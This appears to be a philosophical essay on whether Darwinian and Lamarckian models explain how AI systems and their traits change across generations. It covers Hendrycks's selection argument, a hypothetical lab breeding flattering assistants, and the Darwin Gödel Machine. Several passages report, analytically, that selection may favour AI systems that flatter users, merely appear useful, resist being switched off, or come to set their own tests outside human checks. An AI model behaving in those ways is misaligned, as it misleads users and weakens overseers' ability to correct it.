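# Directed design, Lamarckian inheritance and the limits of Darwinian models of AI culture

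## The Darwinian model of culture and its application to AI

Cultural evolution is the change over time in what people learn from one another, such as languages, recipes, manners and ways of building a boat. Researchers who study it follow Darwin in looking at whole populations. Many versions of a song or a tool circulate at once, people adopt some more readily than others, and few copies are exact, so the mix of versions changes. In the last few years, several writers have applied the same model to artificial intelligence. AI systems differ in their values, manner and skills, developers build new systems out of old ones, and some systems leave more successors than others. If that amounts to evolution by natural selection, then what biologists know about selection might help predict how AI systems will change. Critics think the analogy is weak because engineers change their systems on purpose,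 they can pass a skill that one system acquired in use directly to the next, and laboratories and customers choose which systems continue.

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that can affect individuals' behavior and that they acquire from others through social transmission. Cultural evolution is change in that information over time. Variation is the presence of different cultural traits in a population, and transmission is the passage of traits between individuals through observation or teaching. Selection is the process by which some traits become more common and others rarer because people adopt them at different rates. All three changed in Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder from China added variation, Gutenberg's press altered transmission, and a renewed taste for Classical ideals altered selection.

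The term "machine culture" refers to culture that machines generate or mediate, and the board game Go provides a measurable case. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and it played one move that it estimated a human would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved between 1950 and that match. Afterwards it jumped, and players also began to find moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier masters, so they were not simply copying the machine.

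That account covers human culture once it includes machines. AI culture is narrower and consists of the values, styles, habits and techniques that pass among AI systems and the people who build them. For example, a chatbot's habit of opening every answer with a compliment belongs to AI culture if the next chatbot picks it up. The two ideas overlap where Brinkmann and colleagues describe people selecting among machines based on cost, usefulness or how pleasant they are to talk to.

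Researchers dispute how Darwinian such an account needs to be, even for human culture. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish three kinds of model, each a subset of the one before. Evolutionary models require only a population of items whose relative frequencies change over time. Selectional models add that some types do better than others, and replicative models add that types spread by copying. The three researchers think most progress has come from selectional models, although these ignore how much learners reconstruct what they learn. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* takes the more pragmatic approach of judging the label "Darwinian" by its usefulness, since anyone can stretch the word to cover a favourite case. That approach seems right for AI as well.

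### Where a new AI system comes from

A chatbot runs on a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The program combines the weights with the user's text to work out a likely next fragment, and repeats this until it has an answer. Developers don't choose the weights one by one. They start with random weights and run a training procedure in which the program predicts the next fragment of a real document, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of words, the scale that Brinkmann and colleagues give for some language models, produces a model that can continue almost any text.

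Such a general model makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Often they show people several answers, ask which is best, and adjust the weights to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Brinkmann and colleagues liken this to a teacher picking among a student's attempts. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and write a prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes along with the user's message. Two assistants may therefore differ in billions of weights or only in their prompts.

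A laboratory can make a successor model in several ways. It can copy the old weights and fine-tune them further, which preserves most things. It can start again from random weights but reuse the old documents, ratings and methods. Or it can train the new model on text that the old one wrote, which engineers call distillation. A lineage is a series of AI systems in which developers build each one from an earlier one or train it on an earlier one's output. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on what natural selection can and cannot explain about AI, gives GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as a line of descent, although OpenAI trained GPT-3 from fresh weights. GPT-3 got its design, method and approach to gathering data from GPT-2, which is a looser connection than "descent" suggests.

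### Lewontin's conditions

The usual test for natural selection comes from *The Units of Selection*, by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970). Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while three principles hold: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour; different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. None of these principles is stated in terms of genes, which is why people outside biology find the list so attractive. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes the list as a generally accepted, reasonable summary, with most of the disagreement over whether it should include change by pure chance.

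The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, found the wording imprecise. The third principle, that fitness is heritable, is stronger than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring in this generation and height runs in families, the population grows taller even if everyone in the next generation has the same number of offspring and fitness is therefore not inherited. Lewontin's later version requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait. The three conditions in their common form are then variation, heredity and differences in fitness, where fitness is how much a variant contributes to later generations.

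Given the other conditions, heredity requires only that parent and offspring resemble each other more than individuals picked at random from the two generations do, not that copying be exact. Rival AI laboratories train on much the same public text and imitate one another's products, so a new model could resemble its competitors about as closely as it resembles its predecessor. Heredity along the lineage would then be weak, even if the new model closely resembled its predecessor.

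The recipe can fail to produce change even when heredity is strong, as Godfrey-Smith shows with an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve people fall into three classes of four: rich, middling and poor. Two of the rich have two rich children each, and the other two have one middling child each. Two of the middling have one middling child each, and the other two have one poor child each. Two of the poor have one poor child each, and the other two have none. Wealth varies, the rich have more children, and children take after their parents. Yet the next generation again has four rich, four middling and four poor, because children tend to be poorer than their parents, which cancels the effect of the rich having more children. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds to his own idealised recipe the condition that offspring inherit the variation "without directional bias".

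A few authors, including Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin in a 1999 paper on culture, require that variation be random for natural selection to occur. Godfrey-Smith does not. He holds that natural selection can work on variation that is "directed" towards what is useful, though it may then explain less of the result. He also does not separate natural from artificial selection, a distinction he thinks has no theoretical importance within biology. On his account, the fact that engineers design AI systems does not rule out natural selection among them, though natural selection could be present and have little effect.

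### Hendrycks's case that AI meets them

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) makes the fullest attempt to apply the conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where he calls them variation, retention and differential fitness.

On variation, he argues that there will be many AI systems and that they will differ. He expects capable systems to spread gradually, so that no single one takes over overnight. Customers such as armies and advertisers will fine-tune general models for their own purposes. He adds that groups of differing systems make better decisions than one system alone and are less likely to fail all at once. He is plainly right that AI systems vary, and *The Selfish Machine* can list GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini as examples. But his reasons mostly explain why people would want variety, and they are compatible with engineers having planned every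 difference.

Hendrycks sets a very low bar for retention. The condition holds if developers make each generation by copying, learning from or being influenced by earlier ones "in any way". *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), a set of lecture slides from a year later, sorts the routes into copying, modification (fine-tuning, or training from scratch with reused designs and data) and imitation. Hendrycks fairly argues that retention does not require reproduction, since ideas pass from one generation of thinkers to the next without anything like a chromosome. But "some similarity" is a weaker requirement than Godfrey-Smith's comparative one, and Hendrycks does not ask whether models resemble their own ancestors more than they resemble everyone else's models.

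Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates. His main example is the web browser. Chrome gained users by adding features, Internet Explorer lost them by being slow and unsafe, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. He expects accuracy and low cost to help AI systems spread, along with some less desirable traits. A system that only appears useful may do as well as one that is useful, and raters who reward agreeable answers can end up training a system to flatter. Systems that are hard to switch off will also tend to last longer.

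From this, Hendrycks predicts selfish AI systems. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replies that selection under intelligent planning need not favour selfishness.

The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is a condition in his appendix. He writes in the main text that Darwinism needs only three conditions. In the appendix, he restates them more precisely, following Godfrey-Smith, and adds that later systems must retain the variation "without developmental bias". Brandon's example shows why this clause is necessary, and AI development seems more likely to break it than any other, because developers who dislike a trait in one model try to train it out of the next. Hendrycks does answer a related objection, that artificial selection differs from natural selection. He argues that the difference tells us little, because people who select AI systems act under competitive pressure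 and pick what keeps them in business. This may well be true of selection, but it doesn't address what developers do to a system between rounds of selection.

### An invented example: three assistants

A hypothetical example helps to clarify the terms. A laboratory has three versions, or variants, of an assistant. It tests each on a hundred conversations in which the user states a mistaken opinion, and counts how often the assistant flatters the user by agreeing. The variant called Plain does so 15 times, Middling 30 times and Sweet 45 times, an average of 30. Users try all three and rate Sweet highest. The laboratory then builds three successors, two from Sweet and one from Middling. If each successor flatters exactly as often as the variant it came from, the new average is 40.

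The Darwinian terms seem easy to match to this example. The parent is the variant that the laboratory starts from, the offspring is its successor, the trait is the rate of flattery, and fitness is the number of successors, which is two for Sweet, one for Middling and none for Plain. All three conditions hold. The invented example is plausible, since Brinkmann and colleagues think that machines' dependence on human feedback may create selection pressure towards pleasing the people they talk to.

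Parentage is the first thing to become unclear. The laboratory might fine-tune Middling's weights on users' conversations with Sweet and keep the prompt it wrote for Plain. The successor would then have three parents, each contributing something different, and counting it as one offspring of Middling would be a bookkeeping choice.

It is also unclear what counts as offspring. Sweet may run as a million simultaneous copies, each answering somebody. Those copies are exact and numerous, so by one count Sweet is enormously fit. But if the laboratory builds no successor from Sweet, none of the copies leaves descendants. The speed of reproduction matters too. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every individual splits into exactly two, but one type does so faster. The faster type takes over although no individual has more offspring than any other. If Sweet's successors take three months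 to build and Plain's take six, a count of successors per parent will not capture the difference.

Perhaps the laboratory preferred Sweet because it writes better computer code, not because it flatters. Flattery would still become more common, but on Godfrey-Smith's account natural selection would have acted on coding ability, because a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help cause differences in reproduction. With only three variants, chance could also produce the same numbers.

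Heredity can even be reversed. In response to complaints about Sweet, the laboratory might train Sweet's successor to be blunter than any of its earlier models, so that the most flattering parent has the least flattering child. Godfrey-Smith suspects that such reversals may be common in culture. He observes that they look Darwinian to someone who asks whether a population responds to fitness differences, but quite un-Darwinian to someone who cares about adaptations building up over many generations.

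The choice of scale is a further difficulty. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Darwinism and cultural change*, argues that different patterns of explanation suit different "grains" of analysis, in both biology and culture. The population could be the three assistants, or it could be the whole industry's models, with the habit of flattery spreading among them. It could also be the laboratories, some of which go bankrupt. The example doesn't settle which scale to use, and what counts as fitness depends on that choice.

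### Darwinian spaces

Problems like these led Godfrey-Smith to stop looking for one sharp boundary around natural selection. His book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* defines a Darwinian population as any collection of particular things that can evolve by natural selection. The minimal version needs only variation that affects reproduction and that offspring partly inherit. Abrantes (2011), a philosopher who applied the scheme to culture, calls this minimal concept "permissive" because it includes far more than the clear cases. To separate clear cases from marginal ones, Godfrey-Smith scores populations on several scales and treats the scales as the axes of a space. Populations that everybody recognises as Darwinian cluster in one region, and others lie at varying distances from it. The assistants score higher on some scales than on others.

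**Fidelity of heredity** is how closely offspring match their parents. Copied weights match perfectly, better than anything in biology. A successor trained from random weights may match only loosely, and the laboratory can switch between these methods from one generation to the next. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* notes that change needs variation, but not unbounded variation. If developers rebuild a lineage from top to bottom each year, selection has little to accumulate.

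**Smoothness of the fitness landscape** is the degree to which small differences in traits make small differences in fitness. When the landscape is smooth, selection can improve a trait through many small steps. The laboratory's choices may not produce a smooth landscape. If it builds only from the variant with the best ratings, a tiny difference in ratings between Sweet and Middling determines which of them has descendants.

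**Reproductive specialisation** is based on animal bodies, in which only the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm leave descendants in the next generation, while others, such as liver and skin cells, do not. AI systems look similar, since the laboratory keeps a master copy of the weights and the running copies that answer users leave no descendants. But if the laboratory saves users' conversations and trains the next model on them, what happened to the running copies affects that model, as if traits an animal acquired during its life had altered its eggs or sperm.

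**Dependence on intrinsic features** is the degree to which differences in reproduction come from the individuals' own traits rather than their surroundings. One oak may leave more seedlings than another only because its acorn happened to fall in good soil. Hendrycks's browser example also illustrates this, perhaps more than he intended, since Microsoft's monopoly kept Internet Explorer in use by making it hard to avoid. An assistant preinstalled on phones could spread in the same way, and we would learn little from its spread about which traits help assistants succeed.

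*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that competition is also a core attribute of the clearest Darwinian populations, meaning that one individual's reproduction comes at the expense of another's. Assistants inside one laboratory with a fixed budget fit this description well, because two successors for Sweet leave none for Plain. There is hardly any competition when thousands of people each write a prompt for private use.

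So a population can meet the minimal conditions and still differ so much from the clear cases that selection explains very little of its history. Hendrycks partly accepts this when he writes that the conditions make AI risk "a question of degree", though he expects the degree to be high.

How high it is depends on how far AI development departs from the biological pattern in three respects. The first is how much a laboratory's purpose shapes a new variant, and how much the laboratory finds by trying many things and keeping what works. The second is whether a trait that a predecessor acquired during use reaches its successor intact enough for selection to build on it. The third is whether laboratories, users and markets select like breeders with a definite trait in view, or end up favouring traits that nobody set out to produce, such as Sweet's flattery.

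## How new variants arise by design and by trial and error

In the earlier example, a laboratory responds to complaints about Sweet, its most flattering assistant, by building a blunter successor. The staff aim for bluntness rather than waiting for it to appear by chance. They have some experience of what tends to work and money for a handful of attempts. How closely this resembles biological mutation depends on how much of the result the staff could predict in advance and how much they had to find out by trying.

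### What "blind" means

Biologists describe genetic variation as blind, which usually means that useful mutations are no more likely to arise when an organism needs them than when it doesn't (Alex Mesoudi, *Cultural Evolution*, 2011). The classic evidence is a 1943 experiment that Mesoudi's *Foresight in cultural evolution* (2007) also describes. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate colonies of bacteria, exposed each one to a virus, and found that the level of resistance differed a lot between colonies. This is the expected result if resistant mutants had already arisen by chance, because a mutation early in a colony's growth leaves many descendants and a late one leaves few. If the virus had prompted the bacteria to mutate into resistant forms, every colony should have ended up with a similar level of resistance.

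Later experiments qualified the result by showing that starving *E. coli* bacteria activate an enzyme that raises their mutation rate. This makes both useful and harmful mutations more likely, without favoring the useful ones.

New AI variants are not blind in the biologists' sense. For example, blunter assistants are more likely to appear after customers complain about flattery, because the staff read the complaints.

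Psychologists use "blind" in another sense, which goes back to Donald Campbell. In 1960 he argued that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which are any good, test them, and keep the ones that pass. He made very large claims for this process.

*Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories, quotes Donald Campbell as saying that blind variation and selective retention underlie every genuine increase in knowledge. This claim is not true by definition, since one can imagine a world in which people gained knowledge by prayer.

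Campbell never said that blind variation had to be random. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2022) admits that he equated the two for years while promoting the theory, a change he now calls "clearly unwarranted". He lists systematic search among the procedures that can produce blind variations. Someone who searches a grid point by point follows a fixed order but doesn't know which point will be useful.

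A burglar who tries every code on a four-digit lock, from 0000 to 9999, searches systematically and with a goal, but each attempt is blind because he has no idea which code will work. If he learns that the owner used her year of birth, and guesses that she was born between 1940 and 1999, he has 60 codes to try, and each has a 1 in 60 chance of working instead of 1 in 10,000. His attempts are now directed variation, because he makes them with a goal in view and they are more likely to succeed than chance would make them. By the biologists' definition he is no longer searching blindly, because his need has shaped what he tries, but by Simonton's definition he still is, almost entirely, because he knows next to nothing about whether a given code will work before he tries it. People who argue about whether culture is "blind" often seem to be using different definitions.

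Simonton's version scores an idea from 0 to 1 on three measures: *p*, how likely the person was to think of it straight away; *u*, how useful it turns out to be; and *v*, how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand. The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the idea. Its "sightedness" is *p* × *u* × *v*, and its creativity is (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), so a creative idea has to be original, useful and surprising. Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores 1 on all three measures, so its sightedness is 1 and its creativity is 0. An unusual idea based on an informed hunch, with *p* at 0.1, *u* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.5, has a creativity of about 0.41 and a sightedness of about 0.05. If *p* and *v* are both 0.5 and *u* is 1, both scores are 0.25, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind.

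This arithmetic makes Campbell's theory clearer, but once surprise is part of the definition of creativity, creative ideas are blind by definition. Simonton concedes that the theory now looks like a tautology, though he thinks it still yields testable predictions. The definition also leaves open how many of an AI laboratory's improvements are creative in his sense. Many may be more like applying the quadratic formula, such as correcting a known error in the training data.

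### The objection from design

Many social scientists reject Darwinian accounts of culture because people plan. Mesoudi collects examples of this objection from an anthropologist, a historian, a sociologist and the psychologist Nick Chater. Chater wrote that cultural change happens in a world of "sighted watchmakers", unlike the blind watchmaker Richard Dawkins used as an image of natural selection. The book chapter *Guided variation* traces the form of the objection to theology, in which a creator introduces new things through wisdom, plan and purpose, and human beings do the same less perfectly.

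Mesoudi replies that the critics confuse foresight with clairvoyance. A clairvoyant's designs would all work the first time, so there would be no failures for selection to remove. People with ordinary foresight extrapolate from the past and are often wrong, so some of their designs fail and can be selected against. This seems right, but it doesn't show that selection matters much. If engineers' plans failed one time in a hundred, selection would still operate, but a historian of the technology could safely ignore it.

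He also argues that biology has a kind of foresight. Rats that fall ill readily associate the illness with a taste or smell, but much less readily with a sight or sound. Honey bees learn to recognise flowers by odour first, then colour, then shape, which matches how reliable those cues are in the wild. Past selection produced these biases, which make useful behaviour more likely, so directed change and Darwinian evolution can coexist. The comparison with AI is imperfect because what a rat learns usually dies with the rat, whereas a laboratory that directs a change alters the weights that the next generation of models may start from.

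In *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021), Mesoudi rejects both the view that directed variation rules out cultural evolution and the view, held by some of his colleagues, that cultural variation is blind and only selection gives it direction. He asks researchers to study the different sources of non-randomness. *The origin of novelty*, a chapter from the same book as *Guided variation*, uses "coupling" for a correlation between the variants that arise and the variants that selection will favour. Coupling can be partial or total, and a system with some coupling can still change through selection among variants. For an AI laboratory, the useful question is therefore how strong the coupling is at each step of its work.

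### How a laboratory makes a variant

Staff who want to make Sweet blunter would probably start with a written description of how the assistant should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. The writers of such a description choose the intended behavior in advance, but an instruction not to flatter doesn't specify which of several billion weights should change, or by how much.

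Next, the staff choose training data. They might write a few thousand conversations in which an assistant politely tells a user that he is mistaken. They can be fairly confident that this will make the new assistant disagree more often, but much less confident about how far the habit will spread. The assistant may start to contradict users who are right, or become curt with people who want sympathy.

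The staff also need a reward signal, which is the score that the training procedure is designed to raise. For example, they might ask raters to give flattering answers lower scores. The staff use foresight in choosing what to reward, but no engineer plans the answers that the raters compare, so those answers go through a familiar kind of variation and selection. The procedure then calculates which way to shift each weight, whereas genetic mutation involves no such calculation.

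Nobody can work out in advance how heavily to penalise flattery, how long to train, or how much of the new data to mix with the old, so the laboratory trains several candidates with different settings and compares them. Suppose it trains eight. Three flatter about as much as Sweet, two hardly ever flatter but argue with users who are right, and two are pleasantly blunt but write worse computer code. The eighth flatters in 12 conversations out of 100, compared with Sweet's 45, and is otherwise as good as before. The laboratory keeps that one and discards the rest.

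Simonton's distinction between elimination and exploration applies to this step. James Watson was using elimination when he tried to fit the four DNA bases together inside the double helix. He knew that one of four available combinations had to work, so each had a prior chance of about one in four. A paleontologist who digs at a new site with no assurance of finding fossils is exploring. The laboratory was also exploring, because all eight of its candidates might have failed. If it had known that exactly one would succeed, each would have had a one in eight chance.

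The staff's prior knowledge ruled out nearly all possible variants before they tried any. They never considered, for example, an assistant that answers only in Latin or one with randomly scrambled weights. They then picked one of eight candidates by trial and error, and this last step decided whether the product was any good.

The critic Liane Gabora (2013) questions whether such attempts can be treated as competing variants. Her example is Picasso's series of sketches for *Guernica*, which Simonton had used as a case study. Each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so in her view the sketches cannot be treated as a single generation to select from. The eight candidates escape this objection if the laboratory trains them side by side and applies the same tests to each. The objection has some force if the laboratory trains them one after another, because the staff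 can change both the training and their standards between runs. They might see that a heavy penalty produces an argumentative assistant, lighten the penalty for the next run, and perhaps decide that a little flattery is tolerable. The staff then learn from the discarded runs, even though no later model descends from them.

Large searches by AI agents can further blur the line between design and trial and error. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 of a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, roughly 10,000 agents tried different formulations at once and reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours. Putting the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, took another 17 hours. Lo and Zhao think the search resembles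 evolution, since agents generated variants and the promising ones survived. But the agents also shared intermediate findings, which bacteria in separate dishes can't do, and the more the agents shared, the less their attempts resembled independent variants.

### How far foresight reaches

Mesoudi gathers evidence that inventors foresee less than people assume. Thomas Edison intended his 1877 phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed using it to play music. The inventors of the tape recorder, radio, steam engine, computer and camera also misjudged their inventions. Simonton attributes many discoveries to accident, including penicillin, X-rays, Teflon and Velcro. In psychology experiments, people regularly underestimate how long their own tasks will take, and focus on good outcomes while neglecting bad ones.

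Mesoudi acknowledges that researchers may have picked, consciously or not, the cases that suit them in the historical part of this evidence. He calls for a systematic test on a large collection of inventions. He notes that his critics rely on anecdotes too. Neither side has therefore measured the role of foresight.

The Edison example also involves two kinds of prediction. Edison was right that his machine would record and reproduce sound, but wrong about what customers would want from it. Similarly, an AI laboratory could build exactly the blunter assistant it intended and then find that users drift back to Sweet. The second kind of prediction concerns selection, so only the first, which concerns how variants arise, bears on whether variation is blind in the biologists' sense.

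Mesoudi thinks that much of inventors' foresight consists of rules of thumb, even when they succeed by design. A study of Edison's notebooks found that he relied on a few such rules, including pursuing several lines of investigation at once and reusing components from one invention in another. These rules raise the odds that one of the attempts will work, but they don't specify the answer. Similarly, the laboratory's staff know from experience to train eight candidates rather than one.

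In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers push AI systems to be obedient, helpful and cooperative, to the point where the systems are sycophantic and annoyingly cautious. Few developers probably asked for sycophancy, so it looks like an unforeseen side effect of the related traits they did ask for.

More searching does not necessarily correct such a mistake. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them, and keep the best. When the evaluation has the wrong target, generating more variants brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, even though their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly. If the raters in the example secretly enjoy flattery, a laboratory that trains eighty candidates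 will find a better flatterer than one that trains eight. The model is simplified and doesn't show how often real laboratories aim at the wrong target. It does show that we can't rely on trial and error to make up for poor foresight, because deciding what counts as success takes foresight.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

People proposed the changes in the examples so far, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, a language model proposes them. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. As Boudry describes the process, the system picks a parent agent from the archive, and a language model writes a new version of its code. The system then tests the new version on SWE-bench, a set of bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. If the new version works and can do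 something interesting, it can serve as a parent later. Test scores largely determine which agents become parents.

The selection half of this process deserves the name Darwin because it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. The variation half is less Darwinian. Simonton notes that older evolutionary programs, known as genetic algorithms, usually get their variety from random changes. A language model trained on a great deal of software writes changes that look like sensible improvements, which random edits to a program hardly ever do. But the model can't reliably tell in advance which of its changes will help, so the tests are still needed. Its proposals are therefore directed but still substantially blind in Simonton's sense. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two other systems that Lo and Zhao discuss, apply the same method of proposing, testing and building on successes to other computer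 programs.

The agents are good at coding, and producing a new agent is a coding task, so an agent that improves on the tests should also get better at modifying its successors. The laboratory with the eight candidates has no counterpart to this. The starving *E. coli* are a distant parallel, because their capacity to generate useful variation is also a product of evolution. But the bacteria can only raise the rate of change, whereas a better coding agent can raise the proportion of changes that are useful.

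Lo and Zhao credit J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, who argued in 1991 that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves, and that new features would then come from design instead of random variation. Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that a self-improving AI would shape its successors with foresight, so its evolution need not be blinder than evolution under human control. They add that the whole idea remains speculative and poorly understood. Even if they are right, whether the variation is blind depends on whose knowledge is considered. The *v* in Simonton's formula describes what the maker of a variant knows, and once an AI system makes the variant, the knowledge of why a change should work may exist only in that system. The variation could then be quite blind for the people responsible for it, even if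 the AI designed it with foresight.

This worry remains limited for the Darwin Gödel Machine because people chose the tests, and Boudry stresses that none of its agents reproduces outside human control. The worry would grow if a lineage also came to set its own tests. Lo and Zhao warn that an error in such a system's evaluation may persist from generation to generation, and they conclude that people need independent ways to check the results.

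### De-Darwinizing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "de-Darwinizing" for what happens to culture as people take charge of it. *The Selfish Machine* describes the three scales he used, which he adapted from Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces. One runs from bottom-up to top-down design, one runs from random generation to directed search, and one measures how much the participants understand what they are doing. At the Darwinian end, people pass on songs, rituals and superstitions without much thought, while at the other end they deliberately plan and revise their traditions.

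A genetic algorithm that makes random changes sits near the Darwinian end of the last two scales, although a person designed the setup. The Darwin Gödel Machine is some way further along the scale of search. A laboratory that builds a blunter assistant is further still, because it works with a written aim, chosen data and calculated changes to the weights. It is less far along the scale of comprehension, because the staff who know how to make an assistant blunter may be unable to explain why a particular candidate turned argumentative. A single verdict on whether AI development is "directed" hides the fact that a process can be far along one scale but not another.

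Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks, in arguing that AI evolves by natural selection, doesn't say whether AI mutations will be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers, or whether they will be small or large. In the cells of animals and plants, new variation begins with copying errors, which introduce at most about one mutation in ten billion base pairs per generation. A laboratory can copy weights exactly, and engineers would fix any accidental error. Practically all the interesting variation between one assistant and the next therefore comes from deliberate changes made by people or by tools they set running. Boudry and Friederich expect some of these changes to be large leaps, including complete redesigns, whereas natural selection typically moves by small steps.

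AI can still undergo natural selection despite this, because Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from. Boudry and Friederich accept that selection still occurs when guided searches supply the variants. But selection may then explain less of the result, as Godfrey-Smith allowed, and the number of attempts gives a rough idea of how much less. If the staff can produce a blunt assistant on the first attempt, selection among candidates explains almost nothing about its bluntness. If they need eight attempts, it explains something, and if they need eight thousand, it explains a great deal. Boudry and Friederich think that whether selection is guided matters even more than whether variation is directed, since an intelligent selector can breed for whatever she likes even if the variants are random.

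Someone who follows Campbell could answer that the staff's knowledge itself came from earlier trial and error. Engineers know that training on examples of disagreement produces disagreement because other engineers tried it, along with many things that failed. That may well be true, and Mesoudi similarly treats foresight as a product of past evolution. But those earlier trials tested techniques, and the competing variants were ideas in people's heads, in papers and in code, not assistants competing to leave successors. A Darwinian history of training methods could therefore be a good one even where a Darwinian history of the assistants would explain little beyond the traits that nobody knew how to aim for or avoid.

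## How AI systems pass on acquired traits

Suppose the lawyers among Sweet's users keep telling it to state its doubts before answering. Sweet does so each time, but only until the conversation ends. If Sweet's successor states its doubts first without being told to, it has inherited something that Sweet did only because its users asked. Many writers would call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck, who published his theory of evolution in 1809. In the usual illustration, giraffes stretch to reach high leaves, their necks grow longer, and their calves inherit the longer necks.

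People use "Lamarckian" for three different claims. The loosest is that offspring get traits their parents acquired during life. A stricter claim, which I will call write-back, is that the acquired trait alters the parent's hereditary material and reaches the offspring that way. The third is that the changes are directed, meaning they tend to be useful because they come from need, effort or intention.

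One of these claims can easily be true without the others. A daughter who learns her father's trade gets something he acquired, but learning it didn't change his genes. If lame horses had lame foals because the injury had altered their eggs or sperm, that would be write-back without improvement. When the laboratory builds a blunter assistant because customers complained, the change is directed, but Sweet never acquired any bluntness to pass on.

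In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), two scholars of economic evolution, trace part of the confusion about Lamarckism to history. Lamarck did not originate the belief that animals pass on acquired traits, and Darwin held it too. Lamarck also put little weight on will or effort, an emphasis that his hostile critic Georges Cuvier attributed to him. The followers of August Weismann, a German biologist of the late nineteenth century, are the ones who deny that acquired traits are inherited.

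### The Weismann barrier

Weismann argued that only changes to what he called the germ plasm, the hereditary material in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, reach the next generation. A blacksmith's arms thicken from hammering, but the hammering doesn't change the germ plasm in the cells that make his sperm, so his children inherit the capacity for muscle he was born with. Biologists call this one-way relation between germ plasm and body the Weismann barrier.

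Molecular biology later added a chemical argument against Lamarckian inheritance. Cells use RNA to make proteins from DNA, and no known organism reads a protein to rewrite its DNA. Shiju, Arras and colleagues (2025) point out in *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance* that such reverse translation may be physically possible, and that someone has patented a laboratory method for it. Some biologists still describe a few natural processes as Lamarckian, including chemical tagging of DNA and the bacterial immune system CRISPR, but others disagree.

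To see what write-back would require, Hodgson and Knudsen imagine a Planet Lamarck on which giraffes inherit the extra neck length their parents acquired. A calf can't be born with a neck as long as its mother's, because it wouldn't fit in the womb, so it has to inherit instructions for growing a longer neck. Something in the mother's body must therefore find the genes that correspond only to a long neck and change them correctly. A mistake might give the calf a shorter neck or larger feet. Hodgson and Knudsen think this would take something like an expert software engineer, which doesn't exist in nature.

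Another difficulty for Lamarckian inheritance is that most accidental effects of the environment on a body are harmful, so a species that passed on every acquired trait would also pass on bad eyesight and rheumatism. Some filter would have to keep out the harmful traits, and Hodgson and Knudsen argue that only natural selection could have produced one. On their account, Lamarckian inheritance would therefore depend on Darwinian selection and could not replace it.

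### Inheritance or infection

A dog with fleas can pass some of them to another dog, but no biologist would cite this against Weismann's view that acquired traits are not inherited. The example, from Hodgson's 2011 note *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, illustrates an argument that the philosopher David Hull made in 1982. The note's title quotes the claim Hodgson disputes.

Hull held that telling inheritance from infection requires separating hereditary instructions (the genotype) from the body and behaviour they produce (the phenotype). He thought that ideas correspond to genes in culture, so someone who picks up an idea from a friend acquires new hereditary material, much as she might catch a virus. On this view, the process isn't Lamarckian, because she hasn't developed a characteristic that then changed her hereditary instructions.

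The psychologist Susan Blackmore instead thinks that whether cultural inheritance can be Lamarckian depends on what people copy. Someone who knits a jersey by studying a friend's finished one copies the product, including any mistake the friend made, while someone who works from the pattern copies the instructions and not the mistake. Blackmore thinks that copying the product makes Lamarckian inheritance possible. Hodgson and Knudsen object that this distinction can't settle the question until we know which instructions were used to make the product.

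Hodgson and Knudsen's own candidate for the instructions is habit, a learned disposition to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, with behaviour as the product. If a cook adds lemon to a sauce often enough to form a habit, her behaviour has altered her own habit, which looks like write-back. But an apprentice who copies her learns from what he sees her do, and he would have learned the same thing if that had been the only time she added lemon. Hodgson and Knudsen call the change in the cook's habit a "causal cul-de-sac" because it contributes nothing to what the apprentice inherits.

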